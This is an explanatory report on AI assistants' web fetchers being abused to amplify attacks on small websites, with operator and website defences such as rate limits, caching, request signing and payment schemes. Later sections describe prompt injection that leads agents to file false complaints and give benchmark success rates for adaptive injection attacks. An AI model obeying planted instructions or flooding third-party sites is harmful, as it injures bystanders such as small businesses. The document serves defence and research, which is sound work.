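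Internet providers have more success with their own customers. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied a European provider with about two million home customers. In late 2017, scans showed that 1,688 of them had devices attackers could use as amplifiers. Most of these devices ran multicast DNS, a service that helps machines find each other on a home network, and the rest were open DNS servers. The provider emailed some customers and put others in quarantine, where almost every web page they tried to open led to a warning with instructions. The provider had limited space in quarantine and sent warnings only once a week, so which treatment a customer received was largely random.

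| Treatment | Customers | Problem gone by January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and email | 247 | 87% |
| Email only | 169 | 75% |
| No warning of any kind | 1,000 | 53% |

The other customers received a mixture of warnings, or a warning about a different problem. The 53% rate for customers who received no warning is misleadingly high. Almost 30% of them appeared in the scans only once, perhaps because a visitor had briefly connected a laptop. Warnings therefore probably help more than the table shows.

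Customers could release themselves from quarantine by pressing a button. Two thirds did, and 86% of those had still fixed the problem. Quarantine makes the warning hard to miss and makes the owner bear a small share of the harm that open amplifiers do to other people. But about 11% of the customers who received a warning complained about the disruption, and the provider could quarantine only 100 customers at a time.

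The provider in this study had a working email address for most of its customers and could restrict their connections. Researchers who find vulnerable machines usually have neither advantage. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) reports that researchers still struggle to find reliable contact details for so many owners.

### Seizing the booters

Police have tried to stop the attackers' suppliers instead. On 19 December 2018, the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 booters. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined the effect of the seizures in traffic from two internet providers and a major internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to each other. Traffic to reflectors fell immediately, but they found no significant change in the traffic that reached victims or in the number of attacks. Vu and colleagues report that data from decoys did show fewer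 attacks, but only for a few weeks.

Before the seizure, Kopp and colleagues had bought attacks on their own network from four booters. Sixteen of these attacks used only 868 time servers in total, out of millions that might have been available. One booter's premium package, which cost $179 instead of $20, used the same time servers but sent them more requests. A booter that lost its website could therefore have started again with a new web address and a short list of reflectors. One of the seized booters soon returned at a new address.

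A larger operation began in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 web addresses and took about half of all working booters offline. Vu and colleagues compared four sets of data:

| Source of the count | Attacks per week before | Attacks per week after |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | about 45,000 | about 25,000 |
| AmpPot, another set of decoys | about 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Netscout, a security company (UDP attacks only) | about 100,000 | about 70,000 |
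| Booters' own published totals | about 55 million | about 45 million |

The booters' totals are much larger partly because decoys and security companies miss many attacks, but booters also have a reason to exaggerate. All four sources show a significant fall that lasted at most six weeks. Attacks often decline around Christmas, so the seizures may explain only part of the fall.

More than half of the seized booters returned, typically within a day. In May 2023 police seized 13 more addresses, but all of those booters returned, and the number of attacks didn't measurably change. However, the booters that came back after the first seizures had 80–90% fewer visitors, and the operation led some operators to give up the business.

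Warning booters' customers may be better value. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

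### Where attackers went next

Attackers still use time servers. Kopp, Dietzel and Hohlfeld (2021), in *DDoS Never Dies?*, counted 170,042 amplification attacks of at least one gigabit per second that passed through a European internet exchange between September 2019 and April 2020. Six years after the clean-up, a quarter of these attacks used NTP, with an average of about 165 servers each. The 87,463 monlist servers left in June 2014 would have been enough for hundreds of such attacks at once.

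Attackers had also added new protocols. Memcached, which they had exploited only since 2018, accounted for 8.9% of the attacks. Attacks through OpenVPN, a program for private connections, grew by more than 500% in the last month of the study, though there were only 464 in all. Older protocols, mostly DNS, NTP and CLDAP, still accounted for 89.9% of the total, so attackers had added protocols more than they had replaced them.

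Attackers replace individual reflectors quickly. *The Far Side of DNS Amplification* (2021) found that on average only 45% of the DNS amplifiers used on one day were used again the next day, while the total number stayed about the same. Closing one server may disrupt an attacker's list for only a day, until the next scan finds another.

The larger change was that attackers moved to botnets, which can flood a victim directly, without reflectors or forged addresses. In late 2016 the Mirai botnet, made up mainly of internet-connected household devices, overwhelmed several well-known targets. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) puts its peak at about 600,000 machines. The timing doesn't prove that the clean-up pushed attackers towards botnets, because badly protected devices were becoming common anyway, and anyone who could take over half a million of them had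 little need for reflectors.

It is hard to say how many attacks use reflection today. Vu and colleagues used Netscout data that showed about 100,000 UDP attacks and 300,000 TCP attacks a week in late 2022. UDP made up about a quarter of that total, and some of the UDP attacks would have come directly from botnets rather than through reflectors. Cloudflare's figure of 3.43% for the third quarter of 2026 covers only DNS amplification. Nobody seems to have published a figure for 2025 or 2026 that covers all reflection protocols, or a recent worldwide count of exposed reflectors beyond DNS.

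### Conditions for success

The time-server campaign met five conditions that other efforts met only in part. Each can be turned into a question about an AI service.

| Condition | Monlist servers | Open DNS servers | Question for an AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable population | Scans could find nearly all of them | Scans found millions but missed some kinds | Can outsiders list the systems that will send requests for a stranger? |
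| Cheap fix | One setting, with no loss of normal service | Limits that may affect real users | Can the operator close the opening and keep the features people use? |
| Safe default | Newer software protected the request | Old routers and settings stayed in use | Is a new installation protected if its owner changes nothing? |
| Reachable owner | Often a provider or a professional administrator | Often a household | Does a report reach someone who can make the change, and how quickly? |
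| Repeated measurement | Weekly scans | Regular public counts until 2017 | Does anyone repeat the same test and publish the results? |

These conditions come from one clear success and several weaker results, so they are a useful checklist, not a rule that always holds. Counting reflectors doesn't seem to be enough to close them, since researchers counted open DNS servers for years while most stayed open. The quarantine study shows that even households will fix their devices if someone can reach them and has some control over their connection.

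The flaw in ChatGPT's crawler was easy to fix, and a single company could make the change, but that company was hard to reach. Flesch tried nine times to report the flaw and got no useful answer.

The large companies' fetchers are also fairly easy to count when they identify themselves and use published addresses. xAI's disguised fetcher would be much harder to include. No one measures any of them repeatedly, and a company can change its retry rules or how it handles stored copies at any time, as Anthropic did while Chen and colleagues were testing. Running the same questions against the same website every week would show such changes, as the weekly scans showed when providers began to block monlist.

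Agents that people run on their own computers are harder to count, because no public list shows where they are. Some may stop when the owner closes a laptop, so a scan would miss them or count them as fixed. Default settings matter most for these agents, because a developer can change the settings for all new installations at once. Older copies will keep the old settings unless they update themselves.

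## What can operators and website owners change?

People want AI assistants to open links, so an operator has to keep its fetcher running while limiting how much traffic a stranger can send through it. Most of the limits are ordinary engineering, but each has a drawback, often that users get slower or older answers.

### Limiting a single call

An operator can require an account for every fetch and record which account made the request. The interface that Flesch found required no account, so OpenAI had none to suspend. The operator can also help the website identify repeat requesters. WordPress passes on the requester's network address, but if an AI company did this, every website could see which household was asking about it. The company would reveal less by sending a random code that stayed the same for each account on one website but differed between websites. The website could block that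 code or quote it in a complaint without learning whose account it was. An attacker with 1,000 accounts would appear as 1,000 codes, so this would help more with tracing attacks than with stopping floods of requests.

Operators can reduce the request amplification factor by capping the number of addresses in one call. With a cap of ten, an attacker who wanted 5,000 requests would have to send 500 calls, which a limit on calls per account might catch. The cap has to cover everything the call sets off, including links the assistant follows and tasks it hands to other agents.

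Such limits make collecting pages in bulk less convenient, but developers can work within them. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a crawler that typically takes no more than 50 pages from each college's website. It waits 8 to 15 seconds between requests to the same site, so 50 pages take about ten minutes, and it saves time by visiting three to five colleges' sites at once.

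Software can remove duplicates from a list of addresses by rewriting each one in a standard form, for instance with the domain name in lowercase, and then comparing them. This catches different spellings of an address but not invented additions at the end, which an operator can't safely ignore when comparing addresses. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which shared caches treated different addresses as the same and showed one user's private page to another. They found no such leak when they tested the AI services with personalised links. To restrict repeated requests without risking such a leak, an operator needs to limit the total number of requests to each website, regardless of the rest of the address.

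### A limit for each website

A per-target limit caps the requests an operator's whole fleet may send to one website, no matter which users prompted them. Engineers often build such limits as a *token bucket*, which gains tokens at a fixed rate, up to a maximum. Each request uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, requests wait or fail.

Suppose the bakery's server can build 30 pages per second. An AI company lets each account ask ten questions a minute, and each question causes one request. A single account can then send the bakery one request every six seconds, which does no harm. But an attacker with 180 accounts can send

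180 × 10 ÷ 60 = 30 requests per second

and fill the server's capacity without any account breaking its limit. With 1,000 accounts, the attacker reaches 167 requests per second.

Now the company adds a bucket for the bakery's website. It gains two permits per second and holds at most 20. In the first minute after a quiet period, the company's fetchers can send no more than

20 + 2 × 60 = 140 requests

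however many accounts are asking. At most 22 of these can arrive in the first second, which the server can handle.

The limit shouldn't shut out real customers. If a magazine praises the bakery and 3,000 people ask their assistant about it within a minute, the outcome depends on whether the company also shares stored copies of pages between users:

| Questions asked in one minute | Requests with no protection | With the limit only | With the limit and shared copies |
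|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker: 10,000, each about a different address | 10,000 | 140 | 140 |
| Customers: 3,000 about one recipe | 3,000 | 140 | 1 |
| Customers: 3,000 about 40 different pages | 3,000 | 140 | 40 |

With the limit alone, 2,860 customers would have to wait or get no answer. Shared copies solve this because a crowd of real customers mostly asks about the same few pages, while an attacker has to keep asking about new ones.

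All the company's machines have to share the count. OpenAI's fetcher used 235 network addresses in the tests by Chen and colleagues. If each address had its own limit of two requests per second, together they could send 470 requests per second. A shared counter avoids this, but each machine must check it before each fetch, which adds a small delay. Several domain names can also lead to one server, so the company should count by the server's network address as well. It would need higher limits for companies like Cloudflare, which serve many websites from one address.

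An operator rarely knows how much traffic a site can handle. It can start with a low request rate and raise it while the site responds quickly, or let the site's owner set the rate. For example, Anthropic's instructions show site owners how to ask its training crawler to wait one second between requests.

### Using up the limit on purpose

The bucket creates a new risk, because an attacker can use up the permits that genuine users need. Twelve accounts each asking ten questions a minute use two permits per second, as many as the bakery's bucket gains. With more accounts, the attacker can keep it empty. If 24 accounts keep asking about new addresses while genuine users cause one request per second, there are five requests for every two permits, and about 40% of the genuine requests succeed. With 1,000 attacking accounts, about 1% of them succeed.

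This attack needs far fewer than the 180 accounts needed to overload the server, but it does less damage. Customers can still visit the bakery's website themselves or use another company's assistant, and the affected assistant can still answer questions about popular pages from stored copies.

The operator can weaken the attack by giving each waiting account a permit in turn. A customer would then wait about 12 seconds behind 24 hostile accounts, but more than eight minutes behind 1,000. Against the larger attack, the operator could reserve half the permits for accounts with a long history of normal use, though new customers would get slower answers during the attack.

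### Copies, failures and redirects

Stored copies reduce load but go out of date. When Chen and colleagues asked about 90 homepages that change often, 65% of Anthropic's answers relied on copies over an hour old, and 7% on copies over a week old. A bakery that corrected the allergens in a recipe would want the stored copy updated much sooner.

A fetcher that already has a copy of a page can ask the server to send the page again only if it has changed. If it hasn't, the server sends a short reply instead. None of the three developer services that Chen and colleagues tested made such requests, although both test servers supported them. These requests mainly save bandwidth, because a site that builds pages from a database may have to do much of the work of building a page to find out whether it has changed.

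Operators could also stop downloading data they won't use, such as the part of a long page beyond xAI's half-megabyte limit. OpenAI's fetcher downloaded Markdown and Word files and then rejected them because of their type, even though the server states the type before it sends the contents.

When a website starts to fail, crawlers and agents should slow down. The draft *Crawler best practices* (Illyes, Kuehlewind and Kohn, 2026) recommends that crawlers respond to error codes and preferably also to slower than usual replies. The draft doesn't cover fetches that a person requests, but the same method would work for them. After several overload errors, an operator could pause all fetches to the site, send a single test request a minute later, and double the wait each time the test fails. This would stop an attack from growing as the site weakens, which could happen with OpenAI's retries.

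The operator must end the pause once the problem is fixed. In one of the tests, OpenAI's answers often still quoted an error after its fetcher had downloaded the repaired page. An operator should also ignore "page not found" errors when deciding whether to pause. Otherwise, an attacker could keep asking about pages that don't exist until the operator stopped fetching from a healthy site.

A limit of about five redirects would cut off the endless chains that xAI's fetcher followed, though it might block access to a few badly configured websites. Each redirect should also count toward the operator's request limit for the site it leads to. Otherwise, an attacker could ask for pages on their own website and redirect every request to a victim's site, while the operator counted them all toward the limit for the attacker's site.

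Chen and colleagues suggest that fetchers label each request as essential to an answer or exploratory, so that an overloaded server can respond to the essential ones first. This would help with ordinary traffic but do little against an attacker, because the fetcher would label requests as essential when the attacker asks about a named page.

### Refusing dangerous links

None of these limits stops an attacker who needs only one request from a trusted address. To stop that attacker, the operator has to inspect each link before fetching it and refuse any that contains database commands or program code. Such a filter would probably have caught the test scripts and the 15-second command that DataDome reported, because they follow well-known patterns.

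The filter would also block some harmless links, such as one that searches a help site for a programming term. It would miss attacks on newly discovered flaws, like the one CroniX exploited, until somebody added them. The operator can't know which text is dangerous to each website's software, so the website still has to check what it receives. But if the filter stops the common attacks, an attacker gains less by using the operator's identity.

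Illyes and colleagues recommend that crawlers only read pages and don't submit forms or other data unless the site's owner has agreed or the site's own code does it. This wouldn't stop an attack contained in a link.

### Limits on what agents do to outsiders

An agent that compares cakes needs to open web pages but not to file complaints. If its browser can't submit forms during that task, a planted instruction to file a complaint will fail even if the model follows it. Software outside the model has to enforce this restriction, because the model may disregard an instruction in its prompt.

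Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested this idea on six agents that worked together on financial documents, giving each agent only the tools for its role. No attack in their tests got an agent to use a tool it hadn't been given, but agents can still misuse the tools they have. With this defence alone, attacks that planted text in documents and other tool results succeeded 34% of the time, down from 43%.

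The researchers then added signed messages between agents, filters on what each agent reads and writes, and a monitor for unusual communication. Together, the four defences reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, though the paper's figures for each type of attack average 3.2%. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second task. The result shows that layering defences helps, but the models dated from 2024 and the attackers couldn't adapt to the new defences, so it doesn't show how well the layers would withstand a determined attacker today.

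When a task requires an agent to contact other people, the software can show the agent's owner the recipient and the exact message and ask for approval. The woman comparing cakes would see a complaint she had never thought of making. But people approve without reading if agents ask too often, so developers should save these requests for actions that affect outsiders or can't be undone.

Operators would need fewer approvals if they required them only above a daily limit for each recipient. Suppose an operator lets its agents send a bakery a combined 20 forms a day without asking their owners. If planted text made the agents write 1,000 complaints, 20 would reach the bakery and 980 would wait for approval from people who didn't want to complain. Once the limit was reached, a customer with a real complaint would only have to press a button to approve it. An attacker who deliberately used up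 the 20 would therefore cause a minor nuisance, whereas using up a request limit can keep customers from getting an answer at all.

Operators also need a way to stop many agents at once. If the bakery reports a wave of complaints, an operator should be able to block all its agents' form submissions to the bakery's website within minutes, look for text that those agents had all read, and keep other agents from reading it. This is practical for agents on the operator's own machines, but an agent on a user's computer would have to download a list of blocked texts and targets regularly. The user could turn this off, and whoever controlled the list could add a business for reasons unrelated to attacks, which would stop agents from contacting it.

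### How well injection defences hold

The most robust models now resist nearly all known injections, but attackers who can keep trying still get through. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model, includes results from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks that had worked on many models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. For most other models, the rate was between 24% and 53%.

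Such scores can worsen without any change to the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on this benchmark. The Fable 5.1 system card reports 4.8% for Opus 5, on a version of the benchmark with 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios. The new attacks probably explain most of the increase, though Anthropic also changed how it tested its models.

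Tests with an attacker that improves its texts are more informative. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones. Anthropic also measured the effect of a scan that looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads:

| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful attempts, no scan | Successful attempts, with scan | Scenarios broken at least once, no scan | Scenarios broken at least once, with scan |
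|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark but did worse in this test, so one score isn't enough to rank models. Anthropic considers the test generous to the attacker, because real attackers don't know how an agent is set up and risk detection with each attempt. But an attacker who practises on their own account needs only one text that works, so the 18 scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded matter more than the 2.05% average.

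A second layer of defence blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios with both layers on, while the attackers' success rate was 3.7% with both off. Anthropic had generated those attacks by testing an older model, so this attacker wasn't adapting to the defences either.

Results from other companies are harder to compare. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for instructions planted in outside content, which implies roughly one failure in 35. PromptArmor, which sells protection, says in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks work on leading models from every provider. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within ten days (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

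Outside testing is becoming more regular. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held several repeats this year of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. It also says Gray Swan has started a bug bounty for agents as customers use them, not just the models inside them. However, the harms in these competitions are mostly stolen or destroyed data, hijacked computers and unwanted payments. A filter trained to block such actions might not flag a polite but false complaint to a bakery. Operators would have to test for that separately.

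### What a small website can do

A website owner can easily verify a crawler's address. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's list for GPTBot had 21 address ranges in August 2026, few enough to put into a firewall. Rules based on the crawler's name need more care because OpenAI changes the version number in it, so a rule written for GPTBot/1.0 no longer matches.

Blocking by address can also block more than the owner intended. According to TrustMyIP, which offers a tool for checking crawlers, several address ranges appear on the lists for both GPTBot and OpenAI's search crawler. An owner who blocks those ranges to avoid AI training may also remove the site from ChatGPT's search results. In robots.txt, the owner can set separate rules for the two crawlers. Anthropic warns that blocking its addresses may prevent its crawlers from reading robots.txt.

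Limiting each visitor's requests helps only against visitors that use few addresses. In the logs of the water-testing organisation in Ithaca, Hoetzlein found that most automated requests already stayed within the usual limits. Hoetzlein's tool, LOGRIP, groups neighbouring addresses and looks for habits that people rarely have, such as visiting a site for more than six hours in a day. Its blocklist would have removed 94% of the traffic. Nobody checked how many of the blocked visitors were people, and a school whose pupils shared one address could exceed the default limit of 100 page views a day. The method suits OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers, which use one or two cloud networks each, but it would work poorly against xAI's, whose addresses were spread over more than a thousand networks.

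Storing finished pages protects a small site from both attackers and crowds, as Partridge's cheap website showed on Mastodon. The owner can also safely ignore meaningless additions to an address, which an AI company can't. If the bakery's software uses only a recipe number, its cache can discard the rest of the address and send the stored page, so an attacker gains nothing by inventing new addresses for the same recipe.

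A challenge, such as a CAPTCHA or a script that the visitor's browser must run, is a less selective defence. None of the three fetchers that Chen and colleagues tested appeared to run scripts, so a script challenge would block genuine customers' assistants along with the attacker's requests. An owner might switch it on only during an attack, and only for pages that take the server a lot of work to generate.

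No study seems to have estimated what these defences cost a small business. Hoetzlein's tool needs only the logs that a web server already keeps, and two servers responded faster as soon as they used its blocklists. But someone has to install the tool and correct its mistakes. A business such as a bakery would probably depend on its hosting company, which could set up caching and limits for all its customers.

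### What blocking costs in visitors

Some website owners block AI crawlers altogether, and Cloudflare began blocking them by default in July 2025. *Towards an Agent-First Web* cites Cloudflare data from around that time on how many pages each company's crawler read for every visitor the company sent back. The figure was about 14 for Google, 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic.

If a crawler read 3,400 of the bakery's pages in a month, these ratios would imply

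Google: 3,400 ÷ 14 ≈ 243 visitors

OpenAI: 3,400 ÷ 1,700 = 2 visitors

Anthropic: 3,400 ÷ 73,000 ≈ 0.05 visitors

On these figures, blocking Google's crawler would lose a site many visitors, and blocking the other two would lose it very few. But the ratios are averages from mid-2025, and they count only people who click through to a website. A customer may ask an assistant for the bakery's opening hours and then walk to the shop, or have an agent order a cake. Blocking a user-triggered fetcher could lose those customers without changing the number of website visitors. Nobody appears to have measured such losses, so an owner who can slow a fetcher down has good reason to try that before blocking it.

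### Complaints that reach a person

A website owner under attack needs someone at the AI company who can act on a complaint. Anthropic gives an email address for problems with its crawlers and asks owners to write from an address that includes their website's domain. This helps show that the sender represents the site, but a bakery that uses a free email account would first have to set up an address at its own domain. OpenAI lists a Bugcrowd page and an email address as security contacts, but they are meant for people who have found flaws in its software.

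CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's usage policy forbids people from bypassing the company's safeguards without its support, and that security experts fear such rules limit what outsiders can study and report. An operator could reduce that risk by promising not to punish researchers who test its fetcher against their own websites.

A useful complaint includes the time, the page requested and the network address in the website's log. To trace it, the operator needs a matching record of each fetch that also identifies the account. For a crawler, the record should name the page where it found the link, because no user asked for the fetch. If a company makes 100 million fetches a day and each record takes 200 bytes, the log grows by

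100,000,000 × 200 = 20 gigabytes per day

Ninety days of records would take up 1.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

The bigger drawback is the loss of privacy, since the log shows what every user asked the assistant to read. The operator can delete old records and let staff search them only to investigate a complaint. But if it deletes them too soon, it may lose the evidence. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was discovered only after two months, so a log kept for 30 days would not have helped.

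The operator can suspend the account, confirm to the bakery that it has done so, and keep the records in case the police ask for them. It doesn't have to tell the bakery who the attacker is. It should also check whether the account's owner was the attacker or someone whose agent had read a planted instruction. In the second case, suspending the account would punish another victim and leave the instruction online for other agents to read.

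## Who could get operators to act together?

A request limit at one AI company protects the bakery only from that company's fetchers, and an attacker can switch to a company without one. All operators would have to adopt similar limits, and few will do so to protect a stranger unless someone gives them a reason.

### Rules that crawlers can ignore

The oldest common rule is robots.txt, which dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022) describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" but that don't control access. A site owner can allow or disallow parts of a site, but can set a crawling speed only for crawlers that support an extension, as Anthropic's do. The standard doesn't mention pages fetched because a user asked for them, so each company decides whether it applies to those fetches.

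The standard includes one safeguard against overload. If a server error keeps a crawler from reading robots.txt, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits, so every crawler that checked the file while the server was failing would have to stay away. Chen and colleagues tested user-triggered fetchers through developer interfaces and saw only Anthropic's request the file. It had done so within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, so it might still be using rules it had read before the server began to fail. The researchers' sites allowed everything, so the test doesn't show whether the fetchers would obey a refusal.

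Many owners have written rules for these fetchers anyway. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the million most visited websites and found that 6.5%, or about 65,000, disallowed ChatGPT-User, though OpenAI says such rules may not apply to it. The same paper cites two studies in which the bulk crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did obey robots.txt. But even full obedience would help little during an attack, because the bakery would have to block a fetcher completely, which would also shut out the customers who use it.

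The draft on crawler best practices by Illyes and colleagues fits the problem better. It recommends that crawlers back off from a failing server and avoid requesting the same page several times at once the way xAI's fetcher does. However, it leaves out user-triggered fetchers, and its security section contains only the placeholder "TODO Security".

The draft also has no official standing. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, and drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them. This one expired on 11 October 2026. Another version, submitted to a different IETF group in April, had an expiry date of 23 October. That group's July agenda (IETF, 2026) gave the subject 15 minutes, "as time permits".

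### Signing each request

The same agenda set aside 40 minutes for a way to prove which operator sent a request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the method, usually called Web Bot Auth. It relies on a pair of keys: a private one that creates signatures and a public one that anyone can use to check them. It works as follows:

1. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a list on its own website.
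2. Before an agent contacts the bakery, its software assembles a short text that includes the bakery's domain name, the location of the key list, and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
3. The software signs this text with the private key and attaches the signature to the request, together with the location of the list.
4. The bakery's server downloads the list, unless it already has a copy, and picks out the matching public key.
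5. If the signature is valid, the server knows that the request came from someone who holds a key on that list. It can then count, limit or block requests under the list's web address.

This would expose the impostors that GreyNoise found, and owners would no longer need to track changes in operators' network addresses. It would also distinguish a company's own agents from programs that other people run on machines rented from it.

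Signing requests wouldn't expose an attacker who steers a genuine agent, because the operator's software signs those requests like any others. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The IETF group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes identifying the end user, describing a bot's intent and tracking its reputation.

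An operator could still use the method to help victims. The draft lets an agent sign additional information, which could include a random code for each account. Meunier and Major advise against signing information that would let others connect a user's activity across websites, but a code that differs from site to site should avoid this. The code would be useful to small websites only if operators agreed on a format, which the draft doesn't define.

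Signatures also create new risks. The minimum signature covers the website's name but not the page or the contents of the request, so anyone who obtains one can attach it to different requests to the same website until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. An attacker who captures a signature on their own website can't use it against the bakery, because it covers the name of the attacker's site. An operator can reduce the risk further by covering the page's address and using short expiry times. If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its list and wait for websites to download the new version.

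Checking signatures can even create a small reflector. A website that receives an unfamiliar signature may download a key list from whatever address the request gives, so an attacker could give the victim's address in requests to thousands of other websites. Each request would cause about one download, much like a WordPress pingback. Meunier and Major recommend limiting the size and duration of these downloads, but this protects the website checking the signature more than the one it contacts. A delivery network that checks signatures for many websites could protect the victim by sharing one stored copy of the key list among them.

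Some operators already sign requests. OpenAI explains in *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* how site owners can recognise its hosted browser by these signatures. Google is testing them with some of its agents, according to *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Search Engine Land reports that even those agents don't sign every request, so Google recommends that site owners keep checking network addresses too. Reliable identification is especially important for Google's agent because, according to Search Engine Journal, robots.txt doesn't restrict it.

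The standard is behind schedule. The group had planned to submit its technical specifications for approval in April 2026, but the signing draft became a working-group document only on 1 September. In November 2025, several participants had pushed back and wanted to define the problem first (IETF, 2025). *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) has since proposed a rival method that would let websites limit bots without tying a request to a particular sender. That would protect users' privacy and might stop a flood, but it would make an attacker harder to trace.

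### Delivery networks as gatekeepers

Companies that deliver and protect other people's websites can act without waiting for a standard. According to *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), more than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare, which planned to change its default rules for new websites on 15 September 2026. Unless the owner chose otherwise, Cloudflare would block training crawlers and agents on pages that carry advertising. If a crawler served several purposes, Cloudflare would apply the rule for the most restricted one.

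There is a strong case for Cloudflare using this power against amplification. A bakery that blocks an AI company's fetcher loses customers and barely affects the company, but Cloudflare could cut an assistant off from a fifth of the web. Cloudflare can also see attacks move between websites, and can protect owners who have never heard of the problem. It can already penalize a bot by withdrawing its "verified" status, and Chowdhury reports that it now does this when a bot abuses a site's stated preferences about how its content may be used. Cloudflare could also require operators of verified bots to limit what they send to any one website and to answer complaints about attacks.

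Cloudflare also collects some of the information it would need. Its *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* labels the agent's access "intermediary", which means end users can control it. Bots that only their operators control are labelled "direct". A firewall could use this label to inspect requests from agents that users can control more closely, even when it recognises the sender.

The existing defaults, however, are meant to protect publishers' income from advertising, so a bakery without advertisements gets little from them. Cloudflare can also apply its rules for agents only to agents it recognises, so the rules may miss disguised ones such as xAI's fetcher. A company that has the power to act may also choose not to. When Flesch reported the ChatGPT flaw to Cloudflare, the staff handling its reports refused to pass it on.

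The main objection is that a private company would decide which programs may read much of the web. It could set conditions that suit its own business, and Cloudflare sells services for controlling and charging the same crawlers. A new assistant might need the company's approval to reach customers. Chowdhury adds that access terms can be enforced only for sites that route their traffic through a particular company, while the owner of an independent server has only a text file. *Towards an Agent-First Web* argues that agents acting for people should have the same access as those people, with rate limits instead of blanket blocking.

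A condition limited to attack traffic would raise fewer of these concerns than rules about training or advertising. Operators could measure their own compliance, and Cloudflare could publish the threshold, the evidence for each penalty and a way to appeal. A public standard would also let other delivery networks apply the same condition, so an operator's access wouldn't depend on one firm's judgement.

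### Putting a price on each fetch

Some publishers want AI companies to pay for the pages they read. Cloudflare began testing a system for this, Pay Per Crawl, in July 2025. When a crawler requests a priced page, the server returns a "payment required" code, and the crawler must pay through Cloudflare to get the page. Chowdhury proposes an open version that any server could run. In it, a file lists a price for each part of the site and each purpose, agents sign their requests, and the server returns a signed receipt for every page it delivers.

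Would a price deter an attacker? In one of Chowdhury's examples, an agent pays $0.01 for a premium page. A flood of 1,000 requests per second for an hour would then cost

3,600,000 × $0.01 = $36,000

The AI company would receive this bill. An attacker with free accounts would still pay nothing, and one who paid by the token would pay more only if the company passed the charge on. But the company would lose money whenever its fetcher sent a website more requests than its users needed. It would have good reason to limit its spending on each website, which would also limit the requests it sends there.

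The operator would also need that limit because website owners could profit by asking an AI service about their own premium pages. Under the assumptions used earlier, a short question costs about 0.4 cents, so the owner could earn 0.6 cents each time. Repeating this 3.6 million times would bring in $21,600. Stored copies would reduce the profit from repeated pages, but the owner could create new pages.

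A price also helps if the operator refuses to pay. The bakery's server then sends a short refusal instead of building a page, which takes less work. In Chowdhury's implementation, the checks add 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds of processing to each request. At 30 requests per second, the highest figure comes to

30 × 0.65 = 19.5 milliseconds per second

or about 2% of one processor's time. A flood of more than about 1,500 requests per second could still occupy the whole processor with checks.

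It also matters whether operators pay per fetch or per use. In July 2026 Cloudflare said it was starting to reshape its system to pay publishers when their content appears in an answer. This may be fairer to publishers, since Chen and colleagues found that one fetch can supply many users' answers. But it gives operators less reason to avoid unnecessary requests. If xAI's fetcher requests a page six times for one answer, xAI would pay six times under a charge per fetch but only once under a charge per use. To discourage floods, the charge has to depend on the load that reaches the website.

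Small websites may never use either kind of payment. A bakery, for example, wants assistants to read its opening hours and would gain little by charging them. It could instead charge only above a certain number of requests per minute, so that ordinary customers' questions would stay free.

Consent schemes that depend on a stated purpose offer less protection. Chowdhury points out that a signature shows who declared a purpose but doesn't show whether the declaration is true. In an attack through an assistant, the operator might honestly declare that it is fetching a page for a user without knowing that the user wants to take the site offline.

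### Where the law might apply

Computer-misuse law mainly addresses the attacker. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers a person who knowingly transmits information or commands to intentionally damage a computer without authorization. Damage includes making a system unavailable, so someone who floods the bakery through an AI company's fetcher could fit that description. The company would be hard to prosecute under this provision because it didn't intend the damage. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also covers recklessness, but only if the person knows the act is unauthorized. A company that ignored a clear report of an attack would therefore be more exposed to prosecution than one that had received no warning.

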